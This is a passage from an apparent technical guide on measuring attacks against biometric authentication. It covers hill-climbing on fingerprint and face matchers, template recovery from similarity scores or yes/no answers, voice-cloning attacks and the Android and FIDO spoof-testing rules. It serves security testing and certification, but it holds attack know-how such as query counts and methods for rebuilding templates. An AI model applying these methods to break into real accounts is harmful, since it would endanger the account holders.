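If users have to enter a username first, the attacker must submit each probe to each account separately, so seven probes against 1,000 accounts take up to 7,000 login attempts. Per-account lockouts offer little protection, as when an attacker tries one PIN on many accounts. Even if every account locks after five failures, the attacker can make 5,000 attempts and has a 39% chance of opening at least one account.

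The cumulative compromise curve shows the expected share of accounts broken, which after five probes is only 0.05%, or half an account out of 1,000, rather than this 39%. An adaptive attacker who can pick any account should be compared with a baseline attacker who has the same freedom. If the baseline attacker were restricted to one named account, the comparison would count the advantage of choosing victims as learning.

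#### If matches are not independent

The calculation makes two independence assumptions. The first is that each probe succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is reasonable only if every probe comes from a different person.

The second assumption is that matching one person in the database doesn't make a probe more or less likely to match another. Durbet and colleagues also work out what can happen without it. The chance of success per probe could then be anywhere between FMR and N × FMR, which is between 0.01% and 10% for the 1,000-person database. The median could be anywhere from 7 probes to about 6,900. When the chance is 0.01%, a probe that matches anyone matches everyone, so nearly all probes match no one. The figure of seven is therefore close to the worst case for the defender, as long as the attacker picks probes at random.

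Real databases contain people, called wolves, who match many others. If a few wolves account for most of the false matches, a random probe is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But an attacker who has found a wolf during practice can try that person's sample first and is much more likely to succeed. Testers with access to a suitable database can measure a random probe's chance of success directly by comparing outsiders' samples with every enrolled person and counting how many samples match at least one.

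### Cloned voices over six tries

The attackers described so far knew nothing about the individual victim. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) studied an attacker who trains a speech synthesiser on about 15 minutes of recordings of the victim's voice.

The target was the kind of system a bank might use, which asks the caller to say a random phrase so that an old recording won't work. One component checks whose voice it is, a second checks whether it comes from a human or a machine, and a third transcribes the words. A try succeeds only if all three accept, and the attacker sees only the final yes or no. To attack through a banking app, the attacker also needs their own modified phone and may need the victim's PIN, but neither is needed for an attack over an ordinary phone call.

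Cloned voices could already fool the voice matchers, so the researchers focused on the fake detectors. They altered the synthetic speech to remove cues that many detectors use to tell it from human speech. They tested the result on 14 fake detectors, five voice matchers and two commercial transcription services. Against the full combination, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries.

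That figure is the attack's best case, which University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports for some of the less sophisticated systems. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre product, a single four-second attack succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% in under thirty seconds. Six independent tries with a 10% chance each would give 47%, so the later tries seem to have added nearly as much as they would if the chance of success had stayed constant.

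The samples were also better than an average attacker might produce, because Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand synthetic recordings and kept 474, from 48 speakers, that sounded convincing. They couldn't access the leading commercial fake detectors, so they used published ones, nearly all from 2021 or earlier. The results apply to that generation of detectors, and both voice cloning and detection have changed since.

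The success rate rises with each try, even though the attack uses no feedback from the target. The researchers chose the alterations beforehand and made the samples without contacting the target. During a login, the software produces whatever phrase the system asks for, and a rejection doesn't change how it makes the next sample. All the tuning therefore counts toward the practice budget, and the live tries measure a retrying attacker.

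This makes the attack a demanding baseline for showing that learning helps against voice systems. An adaptive attacker with the same recordings would have to beat a success rate of over 40% within half a minute on Amazon's product. On the systems where six tries already succeed 99% of the time, learning could add at most one percentage point, so the tester should compare the two attackers after two or three tries, when there is still room for improvement, or use a system that is harder to break.

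## Measuring attackers who learn from scores or decisions

An adaptive attacker's advantage over one with a fixed list of tries depends mostly on the feedback the system gives. With similarity scores, an attacker can get into most accounts within about a hundred tries. Rejections without scores help very little until the system has accepted an attempt.

### Hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is the oldest way of learning from scores. The attacker submits a sample, reads the score, makes a small change to the sample, and submits it again. If the score rises, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, the attacker undoes it and tries a different one. This continues until the score passes the threshold or the attacker runs out of tries. The attacker doesn't need a sample of the victim's biometric, because the scores gradually reveal what the victim's template looks like.

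Uludag and Jain (2004), in *Attacks on biometric systems*, used hill-climbing against fingerprint templates. Many fingerprint matchers store a list of minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and the attack submits made-up lists. Uludag (2006), in *Secure Biometric Systems*, improved the attack and tested it on 160 accounts, at a threshold with a FAR of 0.1% and an FRR of about 12%. The attack starts with 100 random lists, keeps the one with the best score, and alters it step by step. On one account, the best of the first 100 lists scored 5.6 against a threshold of 12.22. The score reached 8.6 by try 150 and 10.5 by try 175, and the system accepted the list on try 192.

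The attack broke all 160 accounts. It took 182 tries on average, with a minimum of 107 and a maximum of 531. An earlier version, which did not use the usual locations of minutiae, took 271 on average. When the matcher returned random numbers instead of real scores, the attack broke no accounts in 1,200 tries.

That last comparison exaggerates what learning adds, because an attacker without scores would have no reason to submit made-up lists. Strangers' real fingerprints make a better baseline. At a FAR of 0.1%, the constant-risk formula predicts that an attacker using them would break 10% of accounts by try 100 and 41% by try 531. Hill-climbing had broken none by try 100 and all of them by try 531. Relative to this baseline, learning lowered the share of broken accounts by 10 percentage points at 100 tries and raised it by 59 at 531. Against a product that locks permanently after 100 failures,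 the attacker would do better with a collection of other people's fingerprints than with hill-climbing.

This curve also has an unusual shape. Most attacks break the easy accounts early and then slow down, but this one broke no accounts in the first 106 tries and then broke them all. Uludag found that the number of tries needed depended mainly on the system's settings and little on whose finger was under attack. A tester can't extrapolate a curve like this from the early tries.

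### How much the details of the loop matter

Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, showed that small changes to the attack algorithm can greatly change the result. They attacked 150 fingers on two matchers, a program published by NIST and a prototype that runs on a smart card. The attack could alter a list of minutiae by moving or turning one, adding one, replacing one or deleting one.

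In the table, the short budget is 1,000 tries for the NIST program and 640 for the card, roughly the average number an attacker using strangers' fingerprints would need. The long budget is 5,000 tries for the NIST program and 2,000 for the card. The rows for strangers' fingerprints come from the constant-risk formula.

| Matcher | Attack | Broken within short budget | Broken within long budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
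| NIST program | All four changes | 1% | 43% |
| NIST program | All four, only where minutiae usually lie | 5% | 57% |
| NIST program | The same area, no deleting | 19% | 97% |
| NIST program | The same area, only adding and replacing | 27% | 95% |
| NIST program | Strangers' fingerprints | 63% | 99% |
| Smart card | All four, only where minutiae usually lie | 35% | 88% |
| Smart card | The same area, only adding and replacing | 82% | 97% |
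| Smart card | Strangers' fingerprints | 64% | 96% |

A tester who ran only the original attack on the NIST program would have reported that most accounts survived 5,000 tries. Restricting the area and dropping one kind of change left only 3% of accounts unbroken. The best settings also differed between the matchers. Starting with 38 minutiae worked best on the NIST program, but on the card it broke 52% of accounts within the short budget, while starting with 25 broke 82%.

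Against the NIST program, hill-climbing never reached the success rate of trying strangers' fingerprints. Against the card, it was 18 percentage points ahead at 640 tries and about one point ahead at 2,000, when both attacks had broken nearly every account. The constant-risk formula probably overstates the success of strangers' fingerprints somewhat, since accounts differ in how easily they match other people. Strangers' fingerprints are also harder to obtain. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues point out that an efficient brute-force attack needs more than a thousand real templates, while hill-climbing needs none.

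### Faces, and the accounts that survived

*Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2009) tested a version of the hill-climbing attack that doesn't depend on the type of biometric. The attack draws a batch of made-up templates from a statistical model of how people vary, keeps the few that score best, shifts the model towards them and draws again. The researchers tested it on an early kind of face matcher that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns. They attacked 200 accounts, with up to 25,000 comparisons for each.

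| FAR | FRR | Accounts broken | Average comparisons per broken account | Average with strangers' faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 25% | 99% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 86% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

Scores helped attackers more as the threshold became stricter. From the top row to the bottom, the average number of tries rises tenfold for strangers' faces and about fivefold for hill-climbing. The last two columns aren't quite comparable, though, because the hill-climbing average leaves out the accounts that the attack never broke. If we leave out the cases in which strangers' faces would have needed more than 25,000 tries, the bottom-row average for strangers' faces falls from 10,000 to about 7,800.

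The researchers also turned learning off, so that the attack kept drawing from the original model and ignored the scores. This version broke no accounts in 25,000 comparisons. A tester who used it as the baseline would credit learning with the full 86 points in the bottom row. But by the constant-risk formula, strangers' real faces could have broken up to 92% of accounts in the same number of comparisons. At 25,000 comparisons, learning from the scores therefore saved the attacker time and the need to collect photos, but it didn't break more accounts than strangers' faces could have.

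The same 28 accounts survived under nearly every setting of the attack. When the researchers tested these accounts with later photographs of their owners, the system rejected the owners too, so nobody could use the accounts. Their enrolment pictures varied a lot, with glasses in some but not others, or a blurred image among sharp ones. A tester should therefore check whether each surviving account still admits its owner, and separately report those that don't.

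A follow-up, *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (2010), added a second face matcher, which compares parts of the face, and the attack broke into over 85% of accounts on both. The products tested are now outdated, but the experiments showed that a low FAR may not protect a system if attackers can see its scores.

### Recovering a template from about 50 scores

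Hill-climbing uses each score only to decide whether the last change was an improvement, which wastes most of the information in the score. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) measures how many tries an attacker needs when using all of that information.

In this study, each template was a list of 512 numbers. A common score is cosine similarity. For templates scaled to length 1, the matcher computes it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a template had only two entries, 0.6 and 0.8, submitting (1, 0) would return 0.6 and submitting (0, 1) would return 0.8, so two scores would reveal the whole template. Each score gives one linear equation, and 512 independent equations determine 512 unknown entries. If the matcher measures squared distance instead, the attacker needs 513 scores.

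The researchers reduced this number because real faces occupy only part of the space of possible templates. They found the 40 directions in which the templates of 10,000 other face images varied most, and submitted those directions first. About 50 scores were then enough.

They tested the attacks on two public face photo collections, LFW and CelebA, with 300 target people from each. The templates came from the widely used face models ArcFace and FaceNet, with thresholds set for an FMR of 1% or 0.1%. An attack succeeded on a target if the distance between the recovered template and the stored one was within 1% of the maximum distance the matcher accepts. The table gives roughly how many tries each method needed and how long those would take at five a day.

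| Feedback | Method | Tries | Time at five a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Submissions chosen to cover how faces vary | 50 | 10 days |
| Score | Templates of random strangers | 60 | 12 days |
| Score | Random lists, with a face-image generator to fill the gaps | 90 | 18 days |
| Score | Hill-climbing | Over 500 | Over 100 days |
| Yes or no | Search for the edge of the accepted region | Over 10,000 | Over 5 years |
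| Yes or no | The same search, with a face-image generator | 2,000 | 400 days |
| Yes or no | Average of all accepted strangers' templates | Never succeeded | |

This comparison used a basic version of hill-climbing that took random steps of a fixed size, and the test stopped at 500 tries. A better-tuned version would probably do better, as the fingerprint results suggest.

The most efficient attack in the table is hardly adaptive. The attacker can choose all 50 submissions before seeing any scores, and uses the scores only at the end, to calculate the template. If the attacker then submits that template, the cumulative compromise curve stays close to zero for 50 tries and jumps on the 51st, so a test limited to 50 tries would record almost no compromises.

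The figure of 50 may not carry over to other face models. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the 100 most informative directions could reproduce a template in a different model. The reconstructed templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the real ones, where 1 means identical, yet more than 97% would have passed a threshold set for an FMR of 1 in 1 million. So breaking into an account may take far less precision than recovering its template to within 1%, and the tester has to state which of the two a count refers to.

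### Recovering a template from yes or no

An attacker who sees only acceptances and rejections can still locate the template, because the accepted region surrounds it. In two dimensions this region would be a disc centred on the template, and three points on its edge are enough to calculate the centre. With 512 dimensions the attacker needs 513 edge points, or 512 if the matcher uses cosine similarity.

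To find an edge point, the attacker takes one template that the system accepts and one that it rejects, and submits the midpoint. The answer shows which half contains the edge. Each further try halves the gap again, so 20 tries narrow it by a factor of about a million. The attacker also has to find an accepted template to start from, which takes 1/FMR tries on average if the attacker submits strangers' faces. With P tries per edge point and d entries in the template, the average total is

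tries = 1/FMR + P × d

At an FMR of 0.1%, this is 1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 tries. At five tries a day, that would take 2,248 days, or a little over six years. The method recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the templates to within 1%, depending on the face model, photo collection and threshold.

The formula also implies that an attacker gets roughly one equation per try from scores, but only one per 20 tries from yes-or-no answers. With yes-or-no answers, each equation the attacker can do without therefore saves about 20 tries. Rahimi and colleagues used a pretrained generator of face images to rule out templates that no real face would produce. This cut the total to about 2,000 tries, enough for at most 100 edge points instead of 512.

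Earlier work had shown the same pattern for simpler templates made of bits. *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model* (2011) describes a "center search attack", which starts from an accepted sample and flips one bit at a time. If the template has n bits and the matcher tolerates t errors, the attack recovers it in about n + 2t tries. In *Exploit the Leak*, Durbet and colleagues give worst-case counts for several kinds of feedback. Take a template of 128 bits and a matcher that tolerates 12 errors:

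| Feedback | Most tries needed to find the template |
| --- | --- |
| Which bits are wrong, after every try | 2 |
| How many bits are wrong, after every try | 256 |
| Yes or no | About 8 × 10³⁴ to get a first acceptance, then 152 |

The number of attempts needed when the system answers only yes or no is a worst case for an attacker who doesn't know how templates are distributed. Nearly all of those attempts come before the first acceptance, and the attacker begins learning from the answers only after it.

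### The account is already broken

The attack on face templates also starts its search for edge points only after the system has accepted one of the attacker's templates. If the break event is the first acceptance, the account breaks after about 1,000 tries rather than 11,240, and those tries are strangers' faces submitted in no particular order. The adaptive part of the attack therefore adds nothing to that curve. Even if the rule requires repeated acceptance, the attacker could resubmit the accepted template, since a matcher normally returns the same decision for identical data.

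The attacker learns the template itself from the remaining 10,240 tries. This matters for privacy and for other systems that the same person uses. In an earlier paper, *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) turned recovered templates into face images that passed the system more than 98% of the time. The attack also works when the provider keeps every template encrypted, even during comparison, because the answers alone reveal the template. A tester should therefore draw separate curves for first acceptance and template recovery.

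The balance between the two stages depends on the FMR. Rahimi and colleagues tested only the rates in the first two rows below. The remaining rows come from applying their formula to stricter thresholds.

| FMR | Tries to first acceptance | Tries to recover the template, in total | Days to first acceptance at five a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,340 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,240 | 200 |
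| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 60,240 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,010,240 | 200,000 |

At an FMR of 1 in 50,000, the attacker, making five tries a day, would need 27 years just to get started. A better generator of face images would not reduce that time, because it shortens only the later stage.

Converting tries to days can also make the later stage look slower than it is. Many products count only failures and reset the count after a success, so the limit does little to slow an attacker who already has a template that the system accepts. At an FMR of 0.1%, the first acceptance would still take about 200 days, but the other 10,240 tries would take under three hours at one per second, instead of more than five years. The figure of 2,248 days applies only if the system also limits accepted tries, so the tester needs to find out which kind of limit the product has.

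### Images and voices instead of templates

Rahimi and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers directly to the matcher and can run the same face model as the target. Someone holding a phone up to their face can do neither. In their limitations discussion, the researchers call for further study of attacks without these advantages and of systems that watch for suspicious series of attempts.

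Kim and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who submits face images without knowing the target's model. The attacker uses a substitute model to choose the images and to turn the scores into a new face. With 100 scores per person, the attack got past Amazon's commercial face service for 92.8% of the people tested from LFW, at the threshold of 99 out of 100 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On open-source systems with an FMR of 1 in 1 million, it succeeded for 33% to 89% of people. Most earlier score-based attacks needed 4,000 to 50,000 scores. One earlier method also used 100 scores, but it succeeded only 14% of the time at a threshold of 90.

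So an attacker with scores doesn't need direct access to the matcher. But the figure of 100 covers only the scores collected against the victim. The attacker must also submit the finished face, for a total of 101 live tries. The method also uses scores between the attacker's own images, and comparing every pair among 100 images takes 4,950 comparisons. These belong in the practice budget because the attacker makes them once and can reuse them against every victim.

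*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for speech. The attacker has no recording of the victim and submits synthetic audio. A step-by-step search needed about 500 scores, while a method that estimates the voice template from a batch of scores needed 50 and succeeded up to 91.65% of the time. Older attacks that learned from scores needed at least 7,500, but they had to keep the audio close to a chosen recording, which makes the task harder. One older attack that used only yes-or-no answers needed at least 10,000 tries, even though the attacker had a sample of the victim's voice.

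None of these results shows that an attacker can recover a template by submitting images and seeing only yes or no. The search for edge points requires very precise submissions, and converting a template into an image loses precision. When Kim and colleagues tested an older conversion method, this step alone lowered the average similarity to the target from 0.53 to 0.46. An attacker can't narrow a gap by a factor of a million with images that imprecise. The count of 11,240 therefore applies to attackers who can submit templates directly to the matcher, and attacks through the sensor would need to be measured separately.

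The results for images and voices depend on the attacker seeing a score. Hwang and colleagues argue that attackers have access to scores more often than it appears, because a service may send the score to the app even if the screen shows only the decision. A tester who specifies that the attacker sees only "yes or no" should check whether the service also transmits the score.

### What a rejection is worth

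Before the first acceptance, an attacker with yes-or-no feedback has only rejections to learn from. Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023), in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, worked out how much these could help someone trying to match anyone in a database. In their model, each failed try lets the attacker rule out κ templates that would also have failed. An attacker with κ = 0 learns nothing. If templates have n bits and a random one succeeds with probability p, the chance of success on try a, after a − 1 failures, is

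p / (1 − κ(a − 1)/2ⁿ)

The denominator is the share of all possible templates that the attacker hasn't yet ruled out. With 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible templates. If each rejection rules out a billion, a million rejections rule out 10¹⁵, or about 3 in every 10²⁴, and the chance of success on the next try barely changes.

Durbet and colleagues prove that, for long templates, the median number of tries is essentially the same whether or not the attacker learns in this way. The theorem requires that the templates be spread evenly over all possible values, that p be tiny, that κ be far smaller than the square root of 2ⁿ, and that the median number of tries not exceed that square root. With a 20-bit template and κ = 1,000, the condition on κ fails because the square root is only 1,024. After 500 rejections, the attacker would have ruled out almost half of the possible templates,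 and the chance of success would have nearly doubled.

Real biometric templates are not evenly spread. Durbet and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume an even spread for templates that the system has scrambled with a random or secret value for each user, and say that an uneven distribution would help the attacker. The value of κ is also an assumption about how much an attacker can infer, and they didn't measure it on any product.

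At ordinary budgets, an attacker gains little by learning from rejections. Suppose the attacker wants one named account, the FMR is 1 in 1,000, and templates are evenly spread. Each submission can test at most 0.1% of the possible templates, so 150 submissions can test at most 15%, even if none overlap. Random submissions overlap a little, so at least one of the 150 matches 13.9% of the time. Using the rejections perfectly would therefore raise the attacker's chance of success by about one percentage point.

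### When learning changes the curve

There is a more general reason why rejections don't help an attacker against a named account, and it also holds for uneven templates. Suppose the attacker plans to try sample A, then B if A fails, then C if B fails. The attack ends at the first acceptance, so every earlier answer is a rejection, and the attacker could have listed A, B, C in advance. Any plan that depends only on rejections is therefore equivalent to a fixed list, and can't beat the best one.

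This assumes that all rejections look the same. If the system gives two kinds, such as "face does not match" and "try again", the attacker can choose a different next sample for each. That allows two possible samples for the second try, four for the third and 16 for the fifth. If the system returns whole-number scores and rejects everything from 0 to 59, each failed try has 60 possible answers, which allows nearly 13 million possible samples for the fifth try. The attacker can adapt only if rejections differ, but having more possible answers doesn't guarantee that the attacker can make good use of them.

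In the remote identity check specified earlier, an attacker can distinguish immediate rejections from delayed ones, so one who adapts might do better than one who follows a fixed list. On a phone that responds the same way to every failure, an attacker could gain from adapting only by using other information, such as noticing that a mask had slipped.

Unlike rejections, acceptances give the attacker information they didn't already expect. Within one account, they come too late to affect the curve for first acceptance, but they make template recovery possible. Across accounts, they can matter a great deal. For example, an attacker can take a fake that worked on one phone straight to the next.

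When a system returns scores, a test will show the attacker's learning only if it allows enough tries. The attack on Amazon's service would succeed against almost no one in a sitting of 5 or 20 tries. At 150 tries, the example phone's monthly budget, it would succeed against about 93% of people if the phone returned scores and accepted images from the attacker. Testers should therefore set the budget for a score-based attack well above the number of scores the attack needs to collect.

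When a product returns only identical rejections, the tester can save effort by concentrating on the best possible fixed list. Running an adaptive attacker on some accounts is still a useful check. If it breaks clearly more of those accounts than the list does, without reusing what worked on earlier accounts, either the list was poor or the product is revealing more than a yes or no.

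## Testing with physical fakes, and what certificates report

A laboratory that tests a phone with physical fakes does nearly all its learning before it starts counting attempts. It first searches for the fake, and the way of presenting it, that unlock the phone most often. Then it presents that fake in the same way repeatedly, so the result describes a retrying attacker who has practised. This is sensible for a phone that responds to every failure in the same way, because rejections teach a live attacker very little. But the laboratory then condenses its log into an acceptance rate, which doesn't show how many people's phones the fakes unlocked.

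### Android's search for the weakest point

The Android Open Source Project calls the search the calibration phase. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is meant to measure attacks on the system's weakest point, so the tester tunes the fake, how it is presented, and the choice of people to copy. The choice of people matters because a system may perform much worse for some ages, sexes or ethnic groups, and a search using only one face could miss this.

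Each fake has to be good enough that it would match the owner if the phone had no fake detector. Otherwise, every test with that species is invalid. Without this rule, a laboratory could get a low SAR by using blurred photographs.

The tester picks the most reliable angle from the grid described earlier as the "calibrated position" for that species. If no angle stands out, the tester uses the reference position, with the fake straight in front of the phone. This part of the protocol is adaptive, since the phone's responses determine what the tester does next.

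The result can therefore depend on how thoroughly the tester searches. Suppose a fake unlocks the phone on 30% of tries from one angle and never from any other. A tester who tries each angle once has a 70% chance of missing that angle, and would then report a SAR of 0% from the reference position. Trying each angle five times reduces the chance of missing it to 17%, and takes 245 tries over 49 angles, or about two hours at 30 seconds each.

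The tester also has to keep the search results out of the SAR. If a fake works 5% of the time from all 49 angles, ten tries at each will almost always produce at least one angle with two or more successes. Reporting that angle's score would give a SAR of at least 20% for a fake whose true rate is 5%. Android's protocol avoids this by measuring the rate with new tries.

### Ten people, ten tries each

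In the test phase, the laboratory enrols at least ten people and presents each person's fake at least ten times from the calibrated position. It then calculates

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E) × 100%

where E is the number of people enrolled, U is the number of tries on each, and Sᵢ is the number of times the fake of person i unlocked the phone. Suppose the fakes of three people succeed four times, twice and once, and those of the other seven never do. The SAR is 7 out of 100, or 7%. The fakes broke three accounts out of ten, but that information disappears when the formula adds up the successes.

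In this phase, the tester presents the same fake in the same position on every try, whether the previous try succeeded or failed.

A try begins when the tester presents the fake and ends when the phone unlocks or shows a message. If the phone can't get enough data to attempt a match, the try doesn't count, just as it doesn't count towards a lockout.

The minimum is ten tries per person, but the Android Open Source Project recommends aiming for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Its table gives 385 tries per person for that margin, or about 32 hours of testing with ten people. A laboratory that follows this advice will have results for 385 tries on each account, more than the 150 that the example phone allows in a month. It could use those results to draw the compromise curve for a retrying attacker without extra testing.

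The SAR helps decide which of three classes a phone's biometric belongs to. Android sorts species of fake into Level A, for simpler fakes, and Level B, for more demanding ones. The FIDO Alliance also uses these labels. The table shows the highest SAR allowed in each class.

| Class | All species together | Level A | Level B | Any one species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (strongest) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
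| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

The last column matters most to an attacker who searches. Suppose a laboratory tests ten species equally often, five from each level, and the phone rejects nine of them every time but accepts one Level B species on 40% of tries. The phone's overall SAR is 4% and its Level B SAR is 8%, so it meets the SAR limits for Class 3. An attacker who found that species would have a 92% chance of getting in within five tries, if the tries were independent. This is a milder version of ISO/IEC's System 1, which missed one species in ten completely. The Android Open Source Project strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that no single species exceed 7% in Class 3.

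The protocol mainly covers copies of the owner's face or finger. It doesn't test patterns designed to match many people, although the Android Open Source Project considers it plausible that such patterns will one day work against face unlock systems that measure depth.

### Refining a fake that fails

In Android's search, the tester mostly adjusts how they present a fake. ISO/IEC (2024), in the Czech edition of its general testing standard, describes a search in which the tester also goes back and improves the fake itself.

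The evaluator first tries a range of fakes. Any that fool the fake detector at least once go on to extensive testing, which measures the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attack presentations that the detector classifies as genuine. If the APCER exceeds a threshold the evaluator has set, the attack counts as successful. If it doesn't, the evaluator should still try to improve the fake or present it more skilfully. At the strictest threshold, 0%, the fake only has to fool the detector once more during extensive testing, so two successes in total are enough.

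The number of tries each fake gets at the start strongly affects which fakes the evaluator keeps. A fake that works 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so the evaluator will usually drop it. But in 150 independent tries against one account, the same fake would almost certainly get in. An evaluator who expects attackers to make many attempts on the live system should not discard a fake after ten failures.

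ISO/IEC does not require iterative testing for conformance to the standard, and says only that the evaluator "could" report the threshold and the number of tests after the initial screening. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4* (2024), which adapts the standard for mobile devices, does not require iterative testing either, but it does require the report to describe the presenter's training and any changes in how the laboratory made the fakes during the evaluation. These entries may be the only evidence a reader has of how hard the laboratory searched for fakes that work.

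### FIDO's 2,100 transactions

Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's biometric requirements, from January 2025, requires a larger test than Android's minimum. The laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses 14 species of fake, six from Level A and eight from Level B. Level A covers attacks that a layperson could prepare within a day, such as a printed photo from social media. Level B covers attacks that take up to a week, some skill or better source material, such as a video of the victim. The test excludes Level C, which covers attacks that need experts or specialised masks. Android's list for face unlock includes one fake that the FIDO Alliance puts in Level C, the 3D-printed mask.

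The laboratory makes one fake per species for each person, or 210 fakes. It uses each fake in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in all. Rate limiting should be off.

A phone component passes at the stricter levels if it accepts at most 7% of the transactions for each species, or 10 out of 150. At the other levels the limit is 15%, or 22 out of 150. A remote face check has to meet the 7% limit for each species and accept less than 4% of all 2,100 transactions. Because the limit applies to each species, the FIDO Alliance would reject the phone that met Android's Class 3 limits while accepting one species 40% of the time.

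The FIDO Alliance has tightened some requirements and loosened others. Its 2018 draft allowed an acceptance rate of up to 20% for most species and up to 50% for the rest. It introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and added the lower tier, at 15%, a year later. In that later change, it also cut the number of people from 25 to 15, so each person makes up a larger share of the result, and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight.

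#### Where the laboratory can adapt

The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, which requires access to the product. This tailoring is the FIDO Alliance's nearest equivalent to calibration. The laboratory must also give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials well before the test, which no real attacker would do. The vendor could use them to tune the detector to those particular fakes.

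The definition of a species discourages changes once testing starts. If the laboratory changes how it prepares a fake, the result is a new species, which needs 15 new fakes and another 150 transactions. Testers should allow natural variation in how they present a fake from one transaction to the next, but they don't have to respond to failures.

The rules let the tester stop after three fakes and record a rate of 0% if the product doesn't respond to a material at all. An evaluator following ISO/IEC's iterative clause would instead try a better version of the fake to see whether the product responded.

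#### Unreadable fakes count differently

When the sensor can't capture a usable sample, the FIDO Alliance's rules count the transaction but don't treat it as an acceptance, since some products respond to a suspected fake by not capturing a sample. Android excludes these transactions. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 presentations, of which the phone accepts 9 and cannot read 40. The rate is 9 out of 150, or 6%, under the FIDO Alliance's rules, and 9 out of 110, or 8.2%, under Android's. Both set a limit of 7%, so the phone would meet the FIDO Alliance's limit but not Android's.

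If the tester logs unreadable presentations, as recommended earlier, readers can apply either rule.

### Ten acceptances in 150 transactions

Suppose a phone accepts 10 of the 150 transactions with one species. Its acceptance rate is 6.7%, so it passes the 7% limit. The compromise curve depends on whose fakes the phone accepted and when.

| How the ten acceptances fall | C(1) | C(5) | C(10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
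| All ten on one person | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Two on each of five people, on tries 3 and 8 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One on each of ten people, with one new person on every try | 6.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| One on each of ten people, all on the first try | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In the top row, the fakes break 1 account out of 15 because something about its owner makes that person easy to copy. The other 14 accounts resist all ten tries. In the bottom two rows, the fakes break 10 accounts out of 15, but the certificate would look the same in every case.

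The pattern in the bottom row can occur in practice because some fakes wear out. ISO/IEC notes that certain materials become less effective after one or more presentations, and that gelatine is less durable than silicone. Fakes that work once and then deteriorate would produce many first-try successes and few later ones. Presenting each fake nine more times lowers the acceptance rate without making accounts any safer, because a real attacker could make a new fake for each try.

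If all 15 people were equally easy to copy and every try were independent, the constant-risk formula would give a C(10) of 50%. A buyer who sees only the total number of acceptances can't assume this, but can calculate the fewest and most accounts that could have produced that total. Each person has ten transactions, so the minimum is the number of acceptances divided by ten, rounded up. The maximum is one account per acceptance, up to all 15.

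| Acceptances out of 150 | Acceptance rate | Fewest accounts broken | Most accounts broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1 (6.7%) | 1 (6.7%) |
| 3 | 2% | 1 (6.7%) | 3 (20%) |
| 10 | 6.7% | 1 (6.7%) | 10 (66.7%) |
| 22 | 14.7% | 3 (20%) | 15 (100%) |

At the 15% limit, then, a phone can pass even though the fakes broke into every account in the test.

How the tester uses the ten tries can also move a phone from one row of the earlier table to another. Suppose a fake can be presented at ten angles, and each angle always works on one person, with a different person for each angle. A tester who stays at one angle gets ten acceptances, all on the same person. A tester who uses each angle once on everyone also gets ten acceptances, but on ten different people. Both report 6.7%. During calibration, the tester looks for the angle with the highest acceptance rate, but an attacker with ten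 tries wants the ten presentations that together open the most accounts. To measure that attacker, the tester should work through a ranked list of presentations instead of repeating the best one.

The same problem arises across species. Each of the 14 species might get ten acceptances, all on one person. An attacker who works through all 14 fakes would then break 1 account out of 15 if that person is the same for every species, but 14 out of 15 if it is a different person each time, with no more than 14 tries on any account. Either way, a phone component would pass at 7%, although a remote face check would fail the 4% limit.

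### What a buyer should ask for

The FIDO Alliance records the level a product achieved, and the limit for that level, on the certificate and in its product database. The laboratory's report gives more detail, including the acceptance rate, the sample size, the most successful species, and how the laboratory made and used the fakes. The FIDO Alliance doesn't require the report to include results for each person. Only the vendor may share the report with anyone else, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for it.

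The laboratory also keeps a log of every interaction with the product, including preparation and cleaning. It may not send the log to the vendor or submit it to the FIDO Alliance, although the Alliance can ask to see it. Each entry must contain at least the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. These fields don't identify the enrolled person or the fake, so a laboratory that recorded only the minimum might not be able to reconstruct the curve from its log.

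A buyer can therefore ask the vendor to arrange, before testing starts, for a table with these columns:

| Column | Why the buyer needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Code for the enrolled person, the same for every species | To count accounts, and to see whether different fakes break the same ones |
| Codes for the species and the individual fake | To compare species, and to spot fakes that wear out or get replaced |
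| Transaction number for that person and species | To place each break on the curve |
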